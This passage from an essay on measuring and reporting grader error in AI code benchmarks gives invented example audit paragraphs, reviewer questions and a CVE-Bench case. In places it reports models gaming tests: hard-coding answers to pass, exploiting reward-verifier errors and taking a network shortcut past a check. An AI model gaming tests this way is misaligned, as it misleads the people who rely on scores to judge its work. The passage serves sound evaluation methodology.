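> After training, our model passed 2,000 of 10,000 held-out Python problems (20.0%), with one sample per problem. The final grader was version 2.3 of our test suite, run on Python 3.12 with a 10-second limit, and it returned a verdict on every output. A different suite supplied the training reward, and we did not select among outputs. On 14 September 2026, two programmers who could not see the verdicts checked random samples of 200 accepted and 200 rejected programs from the final checkpoint. They found that 30 of the accepted programs were wrong and 6 of the rejected ones were correct, and confirmed each error by running a reference solution on the same inputs. The FPR is 3.7% (approximate 95% range 2.7–5.0%), the FNR is 12.4% (6–23%) and precision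 is 85% (79–89%). Estimated accuracy is 19.4%. The same audit of the starting model gave an FPR of 3.5% and an FNR of 13.1%. We also gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the tests but no solutions, and three attempts at each of 200 random problems. On 11 of them, it got a wrong program past the tests, always by hard-coding answers. Of the 2,000 passing programs from our model, 14 also hard-coded answers. We have not fixed these tests. All outputs, verdicts and audit labels are public.

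The correction lowers the headline score only slightly, from 20.0% to 19.4%, give or take about 2 points. Precision matters more to someone who wants to use the programs, because about 300 of the 2,000 that passed are wrong. The grader's error rates are similar for the starting model, which suggests that the gain from training does not come from a change in those errors, although the range for the FNR is wide enough that some change is possible.

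### When authors could measure little

Authors with less time can still state what they did and did not check. This shorter version is also invented:

> We used version 2.3 of our test suite, with a 10-second limit, for both the reward and the final score, so the score may include errors that the policy learned to exploit. One of us read 50 random accepted programs from the final checkpoint and found 7 wrong, which gives a precision of 86% (74–93%). We did not check rejected programs, audit the starting model or search for exploits. All outputs and verdicts are public.

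At five minutes per program, the reading takes about four hours. Authors who don't have that much time can keep the first and last sentences and add that they did not measure error rates. Publishing the outputs and verdicts lets someone else do the audit later, as outsiders did for HumanEval.

### Questions for a reviewer

These questions run roughly from those that could change a claim most to those that could change it least:

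1. Did the verifier that produced the score also select the outputs or supply the reward? If it did, the score counts the verifier's own mistakes as successes.
2. Could the model reach the answers, the tests or the grading code, and how many passing outputs took advantage of that?
3. How many accepted outputs are wrong among those that matter most to the claim? For pass@k, these are the outputs on problems with only one or two successes. For a claim about speed, they are the fastest few.
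4. Did the authors measure error rates separately for each model they compared, or for the model before and after training? Without separate rates, a reader can't rule out a reversed ranking like the one in Fiedler's experiment.
5. Does a second answer extractor give the same gain?
6. How large would the error rates have to be to reverse the conclusion, and does the audit rule that out? The answer depends on the sample size and on how often the reference standard is wrong.
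7. Which version, tolerance and time limit did the verifier use, and how did the authors count missing verdicts?

The last question belongs near the top if a rule-based matcher graded answers that can take many forms, as on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

A reviewer with access to the outputs can start on the third question by reading ten randomly chosen accepted outputs. If all ten are correct, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is probably below 26%. That is a weak guarantee, but one or two wrong outputs in the ten would be a good reason to ask for a full audit.

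### Whether checklists change anything

Authors might fill in a long checklist without learning anything about their verifier. They could truthfully say they validated the grader against human judgment whether it errs 2% or 30% of the time. OpenAI's account of the human review behind SWE-bench Verified had the same weakness.

The best evidence that a checklist can help comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. Zhu and colleagues applied their own checklist to it and found that the grader counted one kind of database attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the log, even if the command had never run. This error had inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. They also noticed that agents passed another check suspiciously often, and traced this to a shortcut through the test network. Closing the shortcut lowered success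 rates by a further 10%.

This is only one benchmark, and the people who wrote the checklist applied it themselves while they could still change the grader. The case shows that working through specific questions can uncover serious faults, but it is weak evidence that a form completed on the day of submission would do the same.

Asking for counts instead of yes-or-no answers should make empty compliance harder. Someone has to read 200 programs to write "30 of 200 accepted programs were wrong", and others can check the count if the outputs are public. A conference could therefore ask for much less than Gupta and Joshi's full protocol. It could require the name and role of each verifier, the audit counts, and the number of passing outputs that used a known exploit, and accept "not measured" for the last two.
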